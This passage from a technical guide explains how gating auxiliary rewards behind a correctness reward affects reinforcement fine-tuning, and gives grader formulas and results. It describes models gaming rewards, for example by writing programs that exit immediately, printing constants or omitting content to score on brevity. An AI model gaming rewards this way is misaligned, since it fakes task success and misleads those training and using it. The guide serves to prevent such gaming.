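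In the brevity test, the 4B model trained with the gate reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain average and 0.634 for correctness alone. Its responses were 44% shorter than with correctness alone. In the test with the negative-answer reward, the gated model matched correctness-only training, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative.

The gate also worked for programs. When the auxiliary reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program met, training on the plain average led the 4B model to write programs that exited immediately. Its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.585 for the gate and 0.593 for correctness alone. With a more realistic limit of 60 milliseconds, the gate kept pass@4 at 0.595 and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

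#### What the gate costs

Training for brevity still reduced accuracy somewhat. On single attempts, the 4B model answered 43.8% correctly with the gate and 50.3% with correctness alone. The loss was larger for Llama, where the gate gave 65.7% and 62.7% on the two models, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone. The adjustable weight also kept accuracy above 60% on both, so the gate's lead there was small.

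Part of the loss may occur because GRPO can give long correct answers a negative advantage. Suppose a group has five short correct answers, one long correct answer and two wrong ones. With λ = 1, the long correct answer scores below the group's average and gets an advantage of −0.44. With λ = 0.25, it scores 0.8 and gets +0.18. A smaller λ should therefore hurt accuracy less, but when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% with no clear trend.

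The gate also has a less obvious drawback. In their results, 38.6% of the 1.7B model's responses were short and wrong with the gate, up from about 7% with correctness alone, even though the gate gave these responses no reward. The model presumably learned to be brief on problems it could solve briefly, then did the same on the others. A customer should therefore check the length of wrong answers as well as right ones.

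The gate needs a primary reward, and Li and colleagues propose a way to choose it. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the reward that moves it least from its starting point, because they think large shifts are a sign of shortcuts. This method picked correctness every time, but it takes an extra training run per reward, and they acknowledge that a small shift doesn't prove a reward is the right one. Most customers already know which score measures the real task and can skip this step. If two scores matter equally, neither is an obvious choice to gate the other. And if the primary grader accepts wrong answers, the gate will give them a bonus too.

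#### When to leave a reward outside the gate

The model learns nothing from a gated reward on prompts it never gets right. This is a drawback if the auxiliary behaviour is a step towards success, such as writing a program that runs.

*GDPO* trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, with a reward for the share of tests passed (the pass rate) and a gated length reward. A second set of runs added an ungated reward for code that ran without errors. Under GRPO, adding this reward cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 14.1% to 3.9% and raised the pass rate from 63.2% to 65.6%. The pass rate also rose on two of the other three benchmarks and fell slightly on the third. With separate standardization, the extra reward again reduced errors, but the pass rate fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks.

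An ungated partial reward can therefore be worthwhile if the main task requires the behaviour it rewards. A model can still game a reward for running without errors, though, by writing a program that just prints a constant. The model in *GDPO* already passed many tests, so it had less to gain from such programs.

### Writing a gate in a grader formula

OpenAI's multigrader accepts the arithmetic that a gate needs. None of the experiments above ran on a hosted service, so both the formulas below and their likely effect are inferences from OpenAI's list of operators and functions. The gate of Li and colleagues would be

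`primary * (1 + L * auxiliary) / (1 + L)`

with a number in place of L. For the record with a name and an email address, the customer could make the exact check on the address the primary score:

`email * (1 + 0.25 * name) / 1.25`

An answer with the wrong address now scores 0 however well it spells the name. If all four sampled answers have the wrong address, the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas OpenAI's average would have trained it to spell the name better. This scoring only makes sense if a correct name is of little use without the address.

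The formula can fail when the primary score gives partial credit, because a wrong answer can then score above 0 and collect part of the bonus. Any short answer with a primary score above 1/(1 + L) beats a fully correct long one, so with L = 1 the threshold is 0.5. L also cancels out again under GRPO when every answer in a group has the same primary score, such as 0.75. The auxiliary score then determines the whole update.

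A threshold can stop the leak. OpenAI's formulas include `floor`, which rounds down to a whole number, so for a score between 0 and 1 the expression `floor(score + 0.1)` gives 1 from 0.9 upwards and 0 below that. The customer can put the whole reward behind this threshold:

`floor(primary + 0.1) * (1 + L * auxiliary) / (1 + L)`

Or the threshold can apply only to the auxiliary part, so that partly correct answers keep their credit:

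`(primary + L * floor(primary + 0.1) * auxiliary) / (1 + L)`

*GDPO* used a rule of this second kind for programs. The main reward was the share of tests a program passed, but the model received the length reward only if the program passed all of them.

Here are the scores from the three formulas with L = 1, using OpenAI's scale for the security questionnaire, where 0.75 means minor omissions:

| Answer | Primary score | Simple gate | Threshold on everything | Threshold on the auxiliary part |
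|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, long | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minor omissions, short | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Minor omissions, long | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wrong, short | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the simple gate, leaving something out to save space raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75. Either threshold removes that incentive. But if the whole reward depends on meeting the threshold, some groups will again have only zero scores, so the third formula is the better choice if the model rarely gives a complete answer.

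The threshold has to be higher than the score of any near miss. That is easy on a scale with five fixed levels but often impossible with fuzzy matching, so the gate for identifiers should be a normalized exact match.
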